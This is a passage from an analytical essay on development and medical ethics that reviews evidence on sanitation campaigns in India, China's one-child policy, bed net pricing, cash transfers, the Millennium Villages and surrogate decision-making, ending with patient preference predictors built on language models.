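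The Central African team wanted to know why ministries left so much of their investment money unspent. It set up a new procedure for communication between the procurement office and the ministries, issued guidelines for feasibility studies and created a budget line to pay for them. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of the investment budget that was spent rose from 1 to 56 percent in health and from 17 to 40 percent in education. In Lesotho, officials closed many government bank accounts and began reconciling the rest every month.

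The Ghanaian team tried to stop ministries from overspending and discovered that senior members of the government had approved much of it. The team suggested naming the worst offenders, but this was politically unacceptable. Nigeria's team wanted more money for primary health care, but the government had none to give after a recession.

Lawson and Harris don't claim to measure what PDIA caused. The countries chose to take part, there was no comparison group, and the Central African figures start the year before the programme did. Eight months is also too short to tell whether a reform will last. Still, three modest successes in countries where reform is difficult compare well with Malawi's record over 25 years. Participants also reported getting better at solving problems and working in teams.

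The failures support the public finance specialist Richard Allen's objection, discussed by Lawson and Harris, that PDIA may be a technical answer to political problems. Choosing problems locally may make this worse, because the officials who choose are rarely the citizens whose money has gone missing, and they may sensibly avoid any problem that implicates their superiors. A PDIA team in Malawi's finance ministry in 2010 might have done excellent work on late payments without mentioning the passwords.

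### Why people with latrines went outside

Using a latrine takes much less skill than running a national accounting system, and a latrine works on the day the builder finishes it. If people own one and don't use it, a lack of training is unlikely to be the reason.

Between December 2013 and April 2014, interviewers asked more than 3,200 rural households in five north Indian states about their habits and beliefs, according to the Sanitation Learning Hub's *Ending Open Defecation Requires Changing Minds* (2014). *Revealed Preference for Open Defecation* (Coffey, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) used this survey and found that more than 40 percent of households with a working latrine had at least one member who defecated in the open. IGC's *Culture, religion and open defecation in rural north India* describes longer interviews with 66 latrine-owning households in India and Nepal, 56 percent of which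 had at least one such member.

Poverty and broken latrines explain only part of this. Open defecation was common even in Haryana, one of India's richest states. r.i.c.e.'s *Why India's sanitation crisis needs more than toilets* reports that most people, when asked for reasons, called it pleasurable, comfortable or convenient. Most also believed it was healthier than using a latrine. r.i.c.e.'s *Healthiness of latrine use vs. OD* explains that people associated open defecation with fresh air, a walk, meeting neighbours and masculine strength, and thought toilets were for the old, the sick and the weak.

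Ideas about purity also matter. r.i.c.e.'s *Purity, latrine use, and religion* reports that many people expected a latrine near the house to give off smells that cause disease, and disliked the thought of cleaning out the pit. Under the caste system, emptying latrines was work for Dalits, whom other castes treated as untouchable, and many people still find it degrading to do it themselves. So a family with a small pit may save it for a grandmother who can't walk far, while the others keep using the fields.

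The government's recommended design has two pits. A family fills one, switches to the other and leaves the first until its contents have decomposed and are much safer to empty by hand. But *Changes in Open Defecation in Rural North India* (Gupta, Khalid and colleagues, 2019) reports that 48 percent of households with two pits in a 2018 survey were using both at once. This gave them the equivalent of a larger pit, which took longer to fill, but meant that neither pit was set aside for its contents to decompose.

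### What the Swachh Bharat campaign changed

In October 2014 India's government launched the Swachh Bharat Mission, a campaign to end open defecation within five years. In late 2018 Gupta and colleagues revisited households from the earlier survey in four of the five states and added new households, for a total of 1,558. The table gives their main results. Coercion here means that officials stopped people from defecating in the open, fined them, withheld public benefits, or threatened to do so.

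| State | People defecating in the open, 2014 | People defecating in the open, 2018 | Households with a latrine, 2018 | Households aware of coercion in their village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bihar | 75% | 60% | 50% | 47% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 65% | 39% | 73% | 50% |
| Madhya Pradesh | 68% | 25% | 90% | 78% |
| Rajasthan | 76% | 53% | 78% | 68% |
| All four | 70% | 44% | 71% | 56% |

This was a large improvement in four years, and nearly all of it came from building. The share of households with a latrine rose from 37 to 71 percent. Among people who had one at home, about 23 percent defecated in the open in both years. If about 98 percent of people without a latrine did so too, the totals come out close to what the survey found:

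2014: 0.37 × 23% + 0.63 × 98% ≈ 70%

2018: 0.71 × 23% + 0.29 × 98% ≈ 45%

Gupta and colleagues emphasise that the campaign did little to change behaviour among people who had latrines, since the share who still went outside stayed at 23 percent. But the number of owners nearly doubled, and many of the new ones had built under pressure, so they might have been expected to be much less keen than people who had bought a latrine because they wanted one. Coffey and colleagues had projected in 2014 that over 40 percent of people in these states would still go outside even if every household had a latrine. If the 23 percent also held for the remaining households once they had latrines, the figure would be far lower. So supplying latrines first seems to have worked better than Coffey and colleagues projected, unless people hid the truth from interviewers because officials had threatened them.

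Many officials took "open defecation free" to mean that households had latrines, not that people had stopped defecating in the open. Village leaders told the researchers that their superiors expected them to declare a village open defecation free once about 80 percent of households had a latrine. This closely resembles the courthouse in the Solomon Islands. Counting latrines could be very misleading. In Rajasthan, 78 percent of households owned one, but 40 percent of the people in those households still defecated in the open.

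People whose household had received money to build its own latrine were almost 10 percentage points less likely to defecate in the open than people whose latrine was built by a government contractor. Contractors often built badly, and officials used them more in poor Adivasi (indigenous) communities, so the gap may reflect quality and poverty as well as choice.

Coercion appears to have worked, at least for a while. Villages where more people reported it had more latrines and less open defecation. One household in four had heard of officials withholding benefits such as food rations, or threatening to. Among latrine owners, Dalit households were more than twice as likely as those outside the disadvantaged castes and tribes to have faced coercion themselves, and Adivasi households almost three times as likely. A separate 2017 survey in Udaipur, Rajasthan, suggests the effect may not last.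 Where people had built a latrine mainly because village officials pressed them to, 45 percent used it, compared with about 80 percent where they had built one for convenience or because little open land was left.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi declared rural India free of open defecation in October 2019. National surveys show great progress, but much less than he claimed. *Measuring open defecation in India using survey questions* (Vyas, Srivastav and colleagues, 2019) cites the 2015–16 national health survey, which put the share of rural households defecating in the open at 54 percent. The next round, in 2019–21, put it at about 26 percent. Both rounds used a question about what the household usually did, so they could miss a man who went to the fields while his wife and mother used the latrine. Vyas and colleagues ran a randomised experiment to measure how much asking about each person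 separately changes the answers.

Latrines fared better than Malawi's software. For most owners the planners' forecast was right, and owning a latrine was enough. The rest lacked a shared belief that latrines are clean and that emptying a pit is ordinary work. They wanted healthy families as much as the planners did but disagreed about what made a family healthy, and they could not change what emptying a pit meant on their own. Gupta and colleagues think the campaign should have dealt with these attitudes directly, which might have made the improvement last longer. Their suggestion is reasonable, but they don't show that any programme has changed such beliefs on this scale.

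Consent was also missing in many villages, but it carries a different weight here than in the case of the woman's letters. One family's open defecation can make a neighbour's child ill, so even Mill would have let the state intervene. It doesn't follow that officials should cut off a poor family's food rations, which puts that family's children at risk too.

### China's rule and Kerala's schools

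In *Development as Freedom*, Sen traces the dispute over family size back to the 1790s. The French mathematician Condorcet predicted that as education spread, people would choose to have fewer children because they would care more about those children's happiness. The English economist Thomas Malthus disagreed, and thought that only hardship would make people limit their families. A government that agrees with Condorcet will build schools, while one that agrees with Malthus may conclude that it has to use force.

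China introduced its one-child policy in 1979. Officials enforced it with fines, dismissals from work and, in many places, forced abortions and sterilisations. The south Indian state of Kerala had no such rule. It had invested for generations in schools and basic health care, and by 1991 a larger share of its women could read and write than in any Chinese province. Sen compares total fertility rates (the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates) in China, Kerala and Tamil Nadu, a neighbouring state with an active but mostly voluntary family planning programme.

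| | 1979 | 1991 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Kerala | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Tamil Nadu | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Sen applies his capability approach to family size, arguing that a woman who can read, earn money and expect her children to survive has more say in how many she has and less reason to have many. He cites an analysis of nearly 300 Indian districts by Mamta Murthi, Anne-Catherine Guio and Jean Drèze, which found that women's literacy and women's work were the factors most clearly linked to lower fertility. He also argues that compulsion harmed girls in China, where many parents wanted a son and the one-child limit encouraged them to abort or neglect daughters. Baby girls in Kerala died at less than half the rate of baby girls in China.

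The comparison arguably starts too late, since China's fertility rate had already fallen from about 5.8 in 1970 to 2.8 in 1979, before the one-child rule began. Most of the fall came without the rule, which weakens the case for it, but the fall wasn't necessarily voluntary. During the 1970s the government campaigned for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children, and local officials put heavy pressure on women to use contraception and end unapproved pregnancies. A defender of compulsion could say that fertility fell faster in China in that decade than it ever did in Kerala. Sen's supporters could answer that China was also sending girls to school, expanding rural health care and bringing women into paid work. Nobody can separate these causes with much confidence.

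Kerala is also unusual in other ways. One large and influential community there traditionally passed property down through women, Christian missions founded many schools, left-wing governments redistributed land, and many husbands went to work in the Gulf. Its family planning involved incentives as well as schooling. In July 1971 doctors at a camp in Ernakulam performed more than 60,000 vasectomies on men who received cash and gifts. Women's work explains less in Kerala than Sen's general argument suggests, since the 1991 census counted a smaller share of women as workers there than in India as a whole.

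Tamil Nadu is partial evidence against the objection that Kerala is a special case. But in Andhra Pradesh, which relied heavily on sterilisation, the fertility rate was down to about 1.8 by 2005–06 even though women there were less literate than the Indian average. Schooling therefore seems to be a good way to reach smaller families, but not the only one. Sen's figures more firmly support the narrower claim that fertility can fall at least as fast as it did under the one-child rule without anything like that rule.

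Coercion went much worse in India than in China. During the Emergency of 1975–77, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties, officials pushed men into sterilisation by threatening their jobs, rations and housing. Doctors performed about 8 million sterilisations in 1976–77. Voters then removed the government, and the number fell to under a million the following year. Sen argues that the episode discredited voluntary family planning too. He notes that fertility stayed high in the northern states of Bihar, Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh and Rajasthan, at between four and just over five children per woman. These were the states where officials had been most coercive and girls' schooling was poorest. Officials there later threatened people's rations over latrines.

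### When the forecast was right

China's planners were right that people would come to want small families, and there was evidence of this in parts of the country while the one-child policy was in force. From 1985 the government let couples in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi province, have two children if they married late and waited between births. Over the next fifteen years or so the county's population grew more slowly than China's as a whole.

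When the Chinese government later tried to raise the number of births, it failed. It allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, and later added cash payments for parents. According to the national statistics bureau, births fell from about 18 million in 2016 to about 9 million in 2023 and under 8 million in 2025. The fertility rate is now around one child per woman. In a 2021 government survey, women of childbearing age said they intended to have an average of 1.64 children, so the legal limit was not what kept most of them from having more.

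The one-child policy reduced the number of women who are now of an age to have children, and it may to some extent have taught a generation that one child is normal. But South Korea and Taiwan never had such a policy, and their fertility rates have also fallen to about one or below. High housing costs, long working hours, expensive schooling and fewer marriages would probably have lowered China's rate to about the same level. Today's parents may be content with one child, but their contentment, like Mary's with her health plan, is not evidence that the policy was justified.

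China's policy lacked consent, and the accuracy of the forecast makes that harder to excuse. If people would soon have chosen small families anyway, compulsion only made the change happen sooner. A planner in 1979 could reply that acting sooner mattered because he feared famine and could not know how quickly fertility would fall. That is a serious reply, but it depends on his uncertainty about what people would want, so it weakens as he becomes more confident in his forecast.

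The forecast was also an average, so it could be right about China and wrong about a couple who wanted a second child in 1983 and would have kept wanting one whatever they read or earned. Doctors in China sterilised more than 20 million people that year, many of them against their will. The government did not allow every couple a second child until 2016, when a woman who had been thirty in 1983 was sixty-three.

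## Bed nets, cash, villages and lessons: which steps could be skipped

The bookkeepers in Malawi and latrine owners in India got a result before they had the habits or beliefs that usually go with it, and some never used it properly. Plenty of other goods need no such preparation, such as a measles vaccine, which protects a child even if her parents have never heard of antibodies. Many others need some preparation, and economists have run large experiments to find out which steps are necessary.

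### Must people pay for a net before they will use it?

Insecticide-treated bed nets cut child deaths by at least a fifth in the parts of Africa where malaria is the leading killer of small children. In the 2000s most families there could not afford one, and donors disagreed about whether to give them away. The economist Jeffrey Sachs wanted nets to be free, while William Easterly, a former World Bank economist, preferred to charge a little. In *The White Man's Burden* (2006), Easterly warned that free nets often ended up as fishing nets or wedding veils, and he praised a programme in Malawi that sold nets to pregnant women for about 50 cents. Those who favoured charging worried that people would not bother to hang a net they had not come to value.

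*Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (Cohen and Dupas, 2010) tested this at 20 antenatal clinics in western Kenya. Four clinics served as a comparison group. Cohen and Dupas randomly assigned each of the other sixteen to offer pregnant women a net either free or for 10, 20 or 40 shillings. The highest price, about $0.60, covered only a tenth of the cost.

Where nets were free, 99 percent of women took one, compared with about 40 percent where they cost 40 shillings. Some weeks later, interviewers made unannounced visits to 226 women who had taken nets and asked to see the nets. About 62 percent of these women said they were using the net, and those who had paid were not clearly more likely to use it than those who got it free. Among everyone who came to the clinics, 65 percent were using one of these nets where they were free and 15 percent where they cost 40 shillings.

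Paying for a net might also make people use it more, because they want to get their money's worth. To test this, Cohen and Dupas held a surprise draw for women who had already put their money on the counter, and some of them got the net at a discount or for free. All the women had been willing to pay, and whether they actually paid made no detectable difference to whether they used the net. Only 132 women took part in this comparison, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

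The price did not direct nets to the women who needed them most, either. Women who paid 40 shillings were no more anaemic than women at the comparison clinics (anaemia is a common sign of malaria in pregnancy). They were more likely to be able to read, which suggests the price partly sorted women by wealth. Nets also protect neighbours by killing mosquitoes, but this works well only once about half of people use them. Under Cohen and Dupas's middle assumptions, free nets would save 27 children's lives for every 1,000 women attending a clinic, and nets at 40 shillings would save 8. J-PAL's *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?* credits this and similar trials with helping to persuade governments and donors to lower such fees.

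The trial doesn't show that people will use whatever they are given for free. These women had heard years of advertising about nets, and clinic staff told them about malaria at their check-ups. Most of them probably valued nets already but were short of cash. Donors could skip charging for the nets, but the trial didn't test whether they could also have skipped the explanation.

When people get a good for free, they sometimes learn from it part of what they would otherwise need explained. In *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, Dupas (2014) offered some Kenyan households a large discount on an improved net. A year later, those households were more willing to pay for another one than households that had not had the discount. For some of them, getting a net early seems to have been part of how they came to want one.

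### What families did with $1,000

A donor who gives away bed nets has decided that families need them, whereas unconditional cash transfers leave that decision to the family. Cash transfers come closest to serving people's present wants, because the donor doesn't have to predict what recipients will want later or teach them anything.

The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural western Kenya, mostly in 2015 and 2016. The money came in three instalments over eight months and equalled about three-quarters of such a household's yearly spending. Researchers chose the villages at random from a group of 653, and every household with a thatched roof in those villages qualified. For *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (2025), Walker, Shankar and colleagues later asked women in all 653 villages about their children and collected records of more than 100,000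 births.

In the comparison villages, about 40 of every 1,000 babies born to eligible households died before their first birthday. Cash reduced this by about 19, or 48 percent, and deaths before the age of five by 45 percent. A second method gave a similar result for babies but a smaller reduction, 31 percent, for under-fives. The figures depend on what families remembered years later, but infant deaths had been about equally common in the two groups of villages before the money arrived, so faulty memory is unlikely to explain the difference.

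Hospital births rose by 45 percent. Women in the last three months of pregnancy or the first three after birth also cut their work by about 24 hours a week, or roughly half. A charity trying to prevent infant deaths might have paid hospital fees, but would probably not have thought of paying women to rest.

Deaths fell most in the kinds of household whose spending rose least over the following year and a half. Some families seem to have used the money for rest and medical care, while others invested it in ways that raised their income later. An evaluator who looked only at spending would have thought the families who saved their babies had gained very little. Sen objected to judging people's lives by income for this reason. Here the families could act on their own priorities without anyone measuring those priorities.

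Infant deaths fell most when a household was receiving money in the month of the birth, and hardly fell when the last payment came before the final three months of pregnancy. After the programme ended, they returned to the level in other villages. The cash paid for a safer birth but didn't leave families able to pay for the next one. Other benefits lasted longer. For example, recipients' consumption was still 10 to 13 percent higher three to seven years after the transfers.

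Income gains from cash grants may not last. Blattman, Fiala and Martinez (2020) followed young adults in northern Uganda who had received grants of about $400 each after submitting plans to start a trade. Four years later, they earned 38 percent more than the comparison group. After nine years the comparison group had caught up in income, although the recipients still owned more. The grants still mattered, because they gave the recipients several better years in their twenties and thirties.

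Cash also helps only if there is something worth buying. A pregnant woman can pay for a hospital birth if there is a hospital, but she can't buy a road to it or a teacher who turns up every day.

### The Millennium Villages

Sachs thought that many African villages were caught in a poverty trap. A very poor family has to eat or sell what it has, so a small gift is soon gone. Above some threshold, it can save, and those savings help it save more. If he was right, small projects would keep failing, but a "big push" in farming, health, schools and roads all at once could lift a village past the threshold for good. Easterly argued that outsiders with a grand plan can't know what each village needs and rarely suffer when they get it wrong. He preferred people he called searchers, who try something small and drop it if nobody wants it.

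The Millennium Villages Project, which Sachs led from 2005, put the big push into practice. Its staff distributed nets and fertiliser, built clinics and schools, trained teachers and health workers, and repaired roads. The project ran for a decade at ten main sites in ten countries, and for less time at several others. *The fog of development*, a commentary in a medical journal, repeats the complaint that this "centrally planned approach" took too little account of local customs. The project's own reporting caused more trouble. Clemens and Demombynes, in *The New Transparency in Development Economics*, describe how critics exposed weaknesses in its early claims of success. Its first public report attributed every improvement in the villages to the project, even though life was also improving in many other villages.

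Two later evaluations compared the project's villages with others. Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues, including Sachs, studied the ten main sites in *The Millennium Villages Project* (2018). They chose similar villages in each country for comparison after the fact and surveyed about 300 households in each group in 2015. Masset, García Hombrados and Acharya, in *Aiming High and Falling Low* (2019), studied a later site of 35 villages in northern Ghana, where Britain provided £11 million between 2012 and 2016. They chose comparison villages at the start and followed the same families for four years, so they could compare how much each group changed. Neither study assigned villages at random.

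| Outcome | Ten sites: project villages | Ten sites: comparison villages | Northern Ghana: estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children under five sleeping under a net | 70% | 49% | +39 points |
| Births with a skilled attendant | 91% | 69% | +27 points |
| People with an improved toilet | 63% | 42% | +30 points |
| Children under five with malaria | 19% | 34% | −6 points (uncertain) |
| Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | 62 | 85 | +4 (uncertain) |
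| Pupils who finish primary school | 69% | 66% (difference uncertain) | −2 points (uncertain) |
| People in poverty, judged by consumption | 60% | 60% | +1 point (uncertain) |

In both studies, the project did best at what its staff could hand out, build or do themselves. A woman can benefit from a midwife, for example, without knowing any midwifery. The project made little or no clear difference to whether people finished school or consumed more, which depend on much else, including prices, jobs, parents and teaching quality. The two studies have conflicting results on malaria and child deaths, which fall between these two groups.

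*Impact Evaluation of the SADA Millennium Villages Project in Northern Ghana* (Barnett, Masset and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened after delivery there. Most of the toilets were built in the last two years, and some were already unused or in disrepair, like many of India's latrines. More children went to school, but they learned little more than before. Some teachers saw a posting to such a remote area as temporary. Children's diets improved, and fewer children were stunted (too short for their age), a sign that they had been better fed over a long period.

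Incomes rose too, but families didn't spend more. They seem to have doubted the extra money would last, so they bought goats and guinea fowl or saved for funerals they had postponed for years. That looks sensible for people whose donors were about to leave, but families who have escaped a poverty trap don't behave that way.

Barnett and colleagues also found that poverty fell on a broader index, inspired by Sen's work, that covers health, schooling and living standards. Better toilets and higher school attendance may explain most of the fall. The index counts a toilet even if nobody uses it, and a year at school even if the child doesn't learn to read. So an index meant to reflect what people can do can improve because of what a project gave them.

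The two teams drew very different conclusions. Mitchell and colleagues found significant benefits on 30 of 40 outcomes, although the ten sites met only a third of their targets. Masset and colleagues reply that this count overstates the project's success because it treats related outcomes as separate, including four on nets, four on malaria and four on anaemia. In northern Ghana they found that the whole package cost more than its parts would have separately, although it was supposed to cost less. Itad, which managed the Ghana evaluation, doubts that the benefits will last.

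Gelman, Mitchell and colleagues, again including Sachs, defend the ten-site results in *Reconciling Evaluations of the Millennium Villages Project* (2022). They point out that Masset and colleagues studied one site for under five years, and that the first two or three went largely on building and recruiting. They also object to treating an uncertain result as if it were zero. The figures for child deaths support that objection, since the margin of error in northern Ghana is about 40 deaths per 1,000 births either way, too wide to rule out the fall of 23 that the ten-site study found. But the ten-site study also has a serious weakness, because the project did best in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania, where the researchers had the least information for choosing comparison villages.

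Gelman and colleagues say the project tested only whether one programme could run so many services at a reasonable cost, not whether the big push works. The ten-site results are encouraging on that narrower question, but they don't settle the argument between Sachs and Easterly, because each was right about different goods. Planners in New York could work out that a village needed nets and midwives, but not what would get its children to learn or its families to spend more.

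### Lessons that move faster than pupils

Giving a child a textbook does little for her if she can't read it. In *Many Children Left Behind?*, Glewwe, Kremer and Moulin (2009) provided the official textbooks to randomly chosen primary schools in rural Kenya. Average scores didn't rise, and only pupils who were already doing well gained, probably because the books were in English, a third language for many children, and were too hard for most of the class.

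Pritchett and Beatty (2012) argue in *The Negative Consequences of Overambitious Curricula in Developing Countries* that whole school systems make this mistake. When they wrote, only about half of fifth-grade pupils in rural India could read a text meant for second grade. In their model, a child learns most when the lesson is close to what she already knows, and less as the gap widens, whereas most accounts of schooling assume that every child in the room learns about the same amount from a lesson. In their simulation of two countries whose children have the same ability to learn, children in the country with the faster curriculum learn much less.

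A simplified version shows why. Suppose a pupil learns from a year's lessons only if the lessons start less than one level above what she knows. If she can learn 0.8 levels a year and the curriculum advances by 1, then after five years she is at level 4, the lessons start at level 5, and she learns nothing more. The table shows the levels that three pupils reach after eight years.

| Pace of lessons | Could learn 0.5 levels a year | Could learn 0.8 levels a year | Could learn 1.2 levels a year |
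|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level a year | 1.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.8 levels a year | 2.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| At the pupil's own pace | 4.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 |

Slower lessons help the two slower pupils and hold back the fastest one. Teaching each child at her own pace avoids this, but a teacher with fifty pupils can't plan fifty lessons. The Indian education charity Pratham developed a compromise, now known as Teaching at the Right Level. Teachers or assistants give the children a short test, then group them by what they can do instead of by age for part of the day.

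Banerjee, Cole and colleagues (2007) tested an early version in schools in Mumbai and Vadodara, reported in *Remedying Education*. Young women from the neighbourhood took children who had fallen behind out of class for about two hours a day and taught them basic reading and arithmetic. By the second year, average scores across the whole school had risen by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly because the weakest children improved. (A gain that size would move a pupil in the middle of the class ahead of about 11 percent of the others.) A year after the programme ended, the gain for the children it had helped had fallen to about 0.1 standard deviations.

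In Kenya, Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2011) worked with 121 primary schools that had money for a second first-grade teacher. About half of the schools, chosen at random, divided pupils between the two classes by their earlier marks, and the rest assigned them at random. After 18 months, pupils in the schools that grouped by marks scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, and both strong and weak pupils benefited. Pupils in the weaker class no longer had strong classmates, but their teacher could now teach at their level.

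The method is easy to water down. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2017) reviews a series of trials in government schools. Training and new materials alone did little, apparently because teachers felt obliged to finish the syllabus and kept teaching as before. In Haryana, where schools set aside an hour a day for teaching by level, Hindi scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations but maths scores didn't. In Uttar Pradesh, Pratham's own staff ran short, intensive camps in schools with volunteers' help, and scores rose by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

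A curriculum that moves too fast fails much as Jane's season ticket for Beethoven would. A student may be glad to know algebra at fourteen, but she can't learn it by sitting through lessons she isn't ready for at eleven. Still, these trials support the path only as a means to a result, because the teachers, like the tutor with the wooden pyramid, already knew what that result should be.

### Sierra Leone's village meetings

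Some programmes are meant to change how people decide, so that they make better choices. In community-driven development, a donor gives a village money and lets it choose what to build, on condition that women and young people take part in the decision. Aid agencies have spent billions of dollars this way, partly because they hope villages will go on making decisions more fairly after the money runs out.

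Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012), in *Reshaping Institutions*, tested a programme of this kind in Sierra Leone a few years after the civil war. They chose 118 of 236 villages at random. Each received grants totalling about $4,700, or roughly $100 per household, and long visits from facilitators who helped villagers form committees and plan projects. Women and young people had to help run the projects.

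Villages in the programme built more schools, latrines, drying floors for grain and other shared facilities, and their trade increased. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the other villages on a combined index of such material benefits. On a similar index of how villages made decisions and worked together, the difference was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Researchers also offered each village a choice between two gifts and watched the meeting where villagers chose. Women were no more likely to speak in villages that had spent years in the programme than in the others.

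Before the programme ended, Casey and colleagues wrote down which outcomes they would examine. They show that if they had instead picked among their many measures afterwards, they could have argued that the programme either strengthened or weakened village institutions. Reports of "empowerment" from programmes without such a plan therefore deserve some suspicion.

Casey, Glennerster, Miguel and Voors returned eleven years after the programme began (*Long-Run Effects of Aid*, 2023). Much of the advantage in shared facilities and market activity remained, and this time they found modest positive effects on institutions. So the programme may have changed how villages make decisions, but slowly and only slightly.

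In *Skill Versus Voice in Local Development* (2023), the same four researchers studied villages that competed for infrastructure grants by submitting proposals. In some villages, they gave residents a short, cheap test to find people with the skills to manage a project, and encouraged the chief to hand the work to them. These villages did about one standard deviation better in the competition than villages where the chief ran things as usual. The years of facilitated meetings brought no comparable improvement.

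Someone who thinks women should have a say in their village, whatever it builds, can fairly object that a grant competition measures the wrong thing. But advocates of the meetings also promised better projects, and a short test was a much cheaper way to get them. The programme also did less to support villagers' own development than its name suggests. Outsiders decided what fair decision-making looks like and required villages to practise it for as long as the money came. This is close to copying an institution, though the copy was a village committee rather than a ministry.

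### When a step can be skipped

People need to do very different things after they receive these goods, and some can wait much longer than others.

| Good | What has to happen after delivery | What waiting costs |
|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccine | Nothing | The child may catch measles |
| Bed net | Someone hangs it every night | More infections each rainy season |
| Cash around a birth | The family spends it on food, rest or care | The baby may die before it comes |
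| Toilet | Everyone in the family uses it, and someone empties it | The family and its neighbours get ill |
| Arithmetic lessons | The pupil understands each step before the next | Little, if she is still learning something else |
| Fairer village meetings | Chiefs, women and young people all accept new habits | It depends on what the village is deciding |

Skipping a step is safest when the benefit doesn't depend on the recipient's own skill. Somebody usually needs the skill, but that person can be a midwife or a capable neighbour. This works for anything one person can do for another, such as filing a claim or building a well, but not for understanding arithmetic.

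People can refuse goods that need continued use even when nobody asked them beforehand, since a family that doesn't want a bed net can leave it in the bag. The donor then wastes some money but hasn't forced anything on anyone. A free net is therefore very different from a threat to withhold food rations from people without a latrine, even if both donors are equally sure that the family will be grateful. The donor can also learn from low use that the forecast was wrong, provided that someone visits to check.

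Agreement is harder to replace. If forty people have to change how they treat one another, a donor can't bring that about by giving something to one of them. Money can get them to act as if they agreed, as it may have done in Sierra Leone, and it will only become clear whether they do agree in the years after the money stops. Waiting for agreement may be necessary, but the people who gain from the old arrangement will usually want to wait longer.

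The harm from delay can outweigh every other consideration. If a donor in western Kenya had insisted on two years of budgeting classes before sending any cash, people might have become better at budgeting. But for every 1,000 babies born to eligible households in those two years, about 19 more would have died. A cautious helper easily overlooks such deaths, because nobody blames the helper for a death that would have happened without the helper.

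This evidence covers a narrow set of goals. Nearly everyone wants their children to survive and learn to read, so the researchers could count deaths and compare test scores without asking whose idea of success they were using. No trial could measure results that way for faith or vocation, so the trials of free nets provide little evidence that an AI should hurry people towards either.

A helper can often both deliver and teach. If the woman says yes, the assistant can file her claim today, and she can take her first reading lesson next week.

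## Predicted choice and supported choice in medicine and disability law

The woman with the letters can say yes or no to a claim or a lesson, but many patients can't tell anyone what they want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Paramedics revived her, but six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and kept alive by tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

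Nobody can help S make up her mind, so her family and doctors have to predict what she would have wanted or decide on some other basis. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when key treatment decisions come up, though some will regain it.

### How well relatives predict

When a patient cannot decide for herself, doctors in most American states turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who should make the decision the patient would have made. This standard is called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates it into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that her doctors should act on the answer.

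Substituted judgment requires less foresight than working out the idealized preferences that Railton or Yudkowsky describe. S's husband has to apply the values she already had to her present illness, without predicting what she would have come to value by forty. A two-year-old has no adult values to apply, so anyone predicting her considered wishes would have to forecast the adult she will become, and that depends partly on her parents and the treatment.

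Even predicting which treatments a patient would want is hard. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report a systematic review of 16 studies. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in 151 hypothetical scenarios, and separately asked their surrogates to guess the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* adds that they were right 79 percent of the time about the patient's current health but only 58 percent of the time about dementia. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either.

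The review also found that surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a small 1997 study in which surrogates predicted more accurately after listening to the patient talk through her values with a researcher.

Surrogates can also guess correctly a high percentage of the time with little insight into what the person wants. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 people said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and their surrogates guessed their answers.

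| | Patient wanted the drug | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate guessed yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate guessed no | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right in 192 cases, or 96 percent. A stranger who guessed "yes" every time would have been right in 195. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

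(0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

Only five patients didn't want the drug, and the surrogates identified one of them. People with unusual wishes are most at risk from a guess based on what most people want, and a relative's knowledge should protect them in particular.

### From surveys to language models

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule that uses no information about the individual patient. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and doesn't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates were right 78.4 percent. Patients' wishes were probably easier to predict in these scenarios than in the rest.

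In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask a large sample of the population about hypothetical treatments and record facts such as age, gender and insurance status. An algorithm would then predict a patient's wishes from the answers of similar people. If most young women with S's background would refuse tube feeding in her condition, the algorithm would predict that S would too.

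Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, want to personalize the predictor. Developers would further train a language model on S's own emails, health records and questionnaire answers. The model might then predict that S, unlike most women her age, would want the feeding to continue. It would also estimate how sure she would have been, and whether she would have cared more about the treatment or about her family's part in the decision. The group was still working on a prototype when it answered its critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

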